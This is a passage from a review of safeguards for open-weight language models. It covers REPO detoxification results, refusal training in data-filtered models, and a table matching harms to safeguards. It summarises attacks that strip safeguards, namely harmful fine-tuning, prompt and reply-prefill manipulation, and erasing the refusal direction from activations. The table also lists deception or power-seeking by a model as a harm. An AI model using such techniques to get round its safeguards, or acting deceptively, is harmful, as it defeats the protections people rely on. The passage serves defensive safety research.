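If filtering doesn't suit toxicity, a developer could try to remove it later. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, developed a method for this called REPO. It uses pairs of continuations of the same text, one toxic and one harmless. A small detector learns to tell them apart from the model's activations at each token, and the model learns to make that impossible:

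minimize α · *L*_retain − (1 − α) · *L*_detector

Here *L*_retain measures how far the model's predictions on harmless text have moved from the original model's, *L*_detector is the detector's error, and α sets the balance between them. The minus sign means the model's loss falls as the detector's error rises. Circuit breaking only moves activations on harmful text away from their original values, but REPO moves them toward the activations for a harmless reply to the same prompt.

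The table shows toxicity before and after fine-tuning on ten toxic examples. The scores run from 0 to 1 and come from an automated tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. Without a safeguard, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 and Gemma-2B scored 0.486.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium, before and after | Gemma-2B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 and 0.294 | 0.215 and 0.257 |
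| Direct preference optimization | 0.224 and 0.357 | 0.244 and 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 and 0.377 | 0.439 and 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 and 0.463 | 0.356 and 0.579 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.332 and 0.678 | 0.412 and 0.402 |

The attack reversed 29% of REPO's effect on GPT-2 Medium and 15% on Gemma-2B, calculated with the share-undone formula used earlier for unlearning. For direct preference optimization, it reversed 46% and 25%, respectively. REPO also resisted an automated prompt search. On Gemma-2B, it resisted an attack that erased a direction from the activations, but the same attack raised GPT-2 Medium's score to 0.308.

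These results weaken the argument that a disposition can't be durable. But the attack used only ten examples, and both models are small and old by current standards. Toxicity may also be easier to erase than compliance, because a model can do nearly all its useful work without writing abuse but can't be useful without complying with requests.

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) treats hazardous knowledge and toxicity as separate unlearning problems. A method's success at removing one is weak evidence that it can remove the other.

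### Refusing what a model doesn't understand

Without refusal training, a filtered model may give a confident but false answer when a user asks about the missing subject, which could harm someone with an innocent medical question. But refusal seems to require recognizing the subject, and filtering might have removed that ability.

Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests, then trying new questions of both kinds. The model trained with medical words removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The loss-masked model, which still received those words as input during training, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model.

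Document filtering worked badly, since the model trained that way refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford don't give a specific reason, but scattered medical sentences in the remaining documents may have reduced the difference between familiar and unfamiliar text.

They suggest that a filtered model learns to refuse by separating words it has trained on from words it hasn't. This would explain why their result differs from the findings on toxicity. Toxic writing mostly uses words that also occur in harmless text, so a model can't recognize it by unfamiliar vocabulary and has to learn how people use the words.

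A second experiment supports this explanation. A simple classifier reading the filtered models' activations distinguished medical from non-medical text nearly as well as one reading the unfiltered model's. It did much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model can therefore learn to refuse questions about a whole missing subject, but it may not be able to refuse questions about one part of that subject while answering questions about another. This is a serious limitation in biology, where a developer may want a model to answer questions about vaccines but refuse ones about making a virus more dangerous.

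The explanation also suggests that the two safeguards could fail together. If an attacker fine-tunes the model on medical papers, the words become familiar, and the model may lose its cue to refuse while it gains the knowledge. Rathi and Radford didn't test that attack on the refusal-trained models. They don't consider filtering sufficient alone and recommend combining it with later safeguards.

Some models, such as those for proteins and DNA, don't hold conversations, so they can't be trained to refuse requests. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals and plants) out of its training data. The developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Once such a model's weights are public, filtering has to work without refusal as a second safeguard.

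### Attacks that need no training

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that research on open-weight safeguards has concentrated too much on fine-tuning. It tested three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a safety-pretrained model from Maini and colleagues' project, and a version of Llama-3.2-1B designed to break down under harmful fine-tuning. One kind of attack manipulated the model's instructions and the opening of its reply. Another removed refusal from its internal activations. (The paper counts both as tampering, although changing a prompt leaves the weights and the model's own computation as they were.)

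Safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning remained brittle under these less resource-intensive attacks, and harmful responses increased substantially. The paper recommends testing a model against changes to its prompts, activations and weights before release. Because it measured harmful responses and did not supply missing expertise, its results concern models' dispositions rather than their knowledge. In the open-book test, a passage in the prompt likewise gets around a knowledge filter without any training.

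### Which safeguard suits which harm

The table below matches several kinds of harm to the safeguards that could address them. The rows on fraud, malware and private information are inferences from what those harms require, not results of direct comparisons of safeguards.

| Harm | What the model needs | Suitable safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert help with a biological weapon, from memory | Precise, uncommon facts | Data filtering, with refusal as a second layer | Fine-tuning on enough good data |
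| The same help, using documents the user supplies | Ability to read and reason | Refusal training or circuit breaking | Fine-tuning |
| Design of dangerous viral proteins with a protein model | Patterns in viral sequences | Data filtering | Public sequences and cheap fine-tuning |
| Disclosure of a person's private details | Specific facts | Data filtering and refusal training | Search tools |
| Malware | Programming skill and some specialist knowledge | Refusal training, with filtering of the specialist part | Overlap with ordinary programming |
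| Fraud and disinformation | Ordinary writing skill | Refusal training | A few examples of compliance |
| Toxic or harassing text | Ordinary words and a disposition to use them abusively | Training against toxicity, possibly with erasure | Larger attacks than researchers have tried |
| Deception or power-seeking by the model itself | A disposition, plus general reasoning | Good examples in pretraining and later training | Further training on unsafe data |
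| False advice on a subject the developer filtered out | Fluent language without the facts | Refusal training | Poor distinctions within the missing subject |
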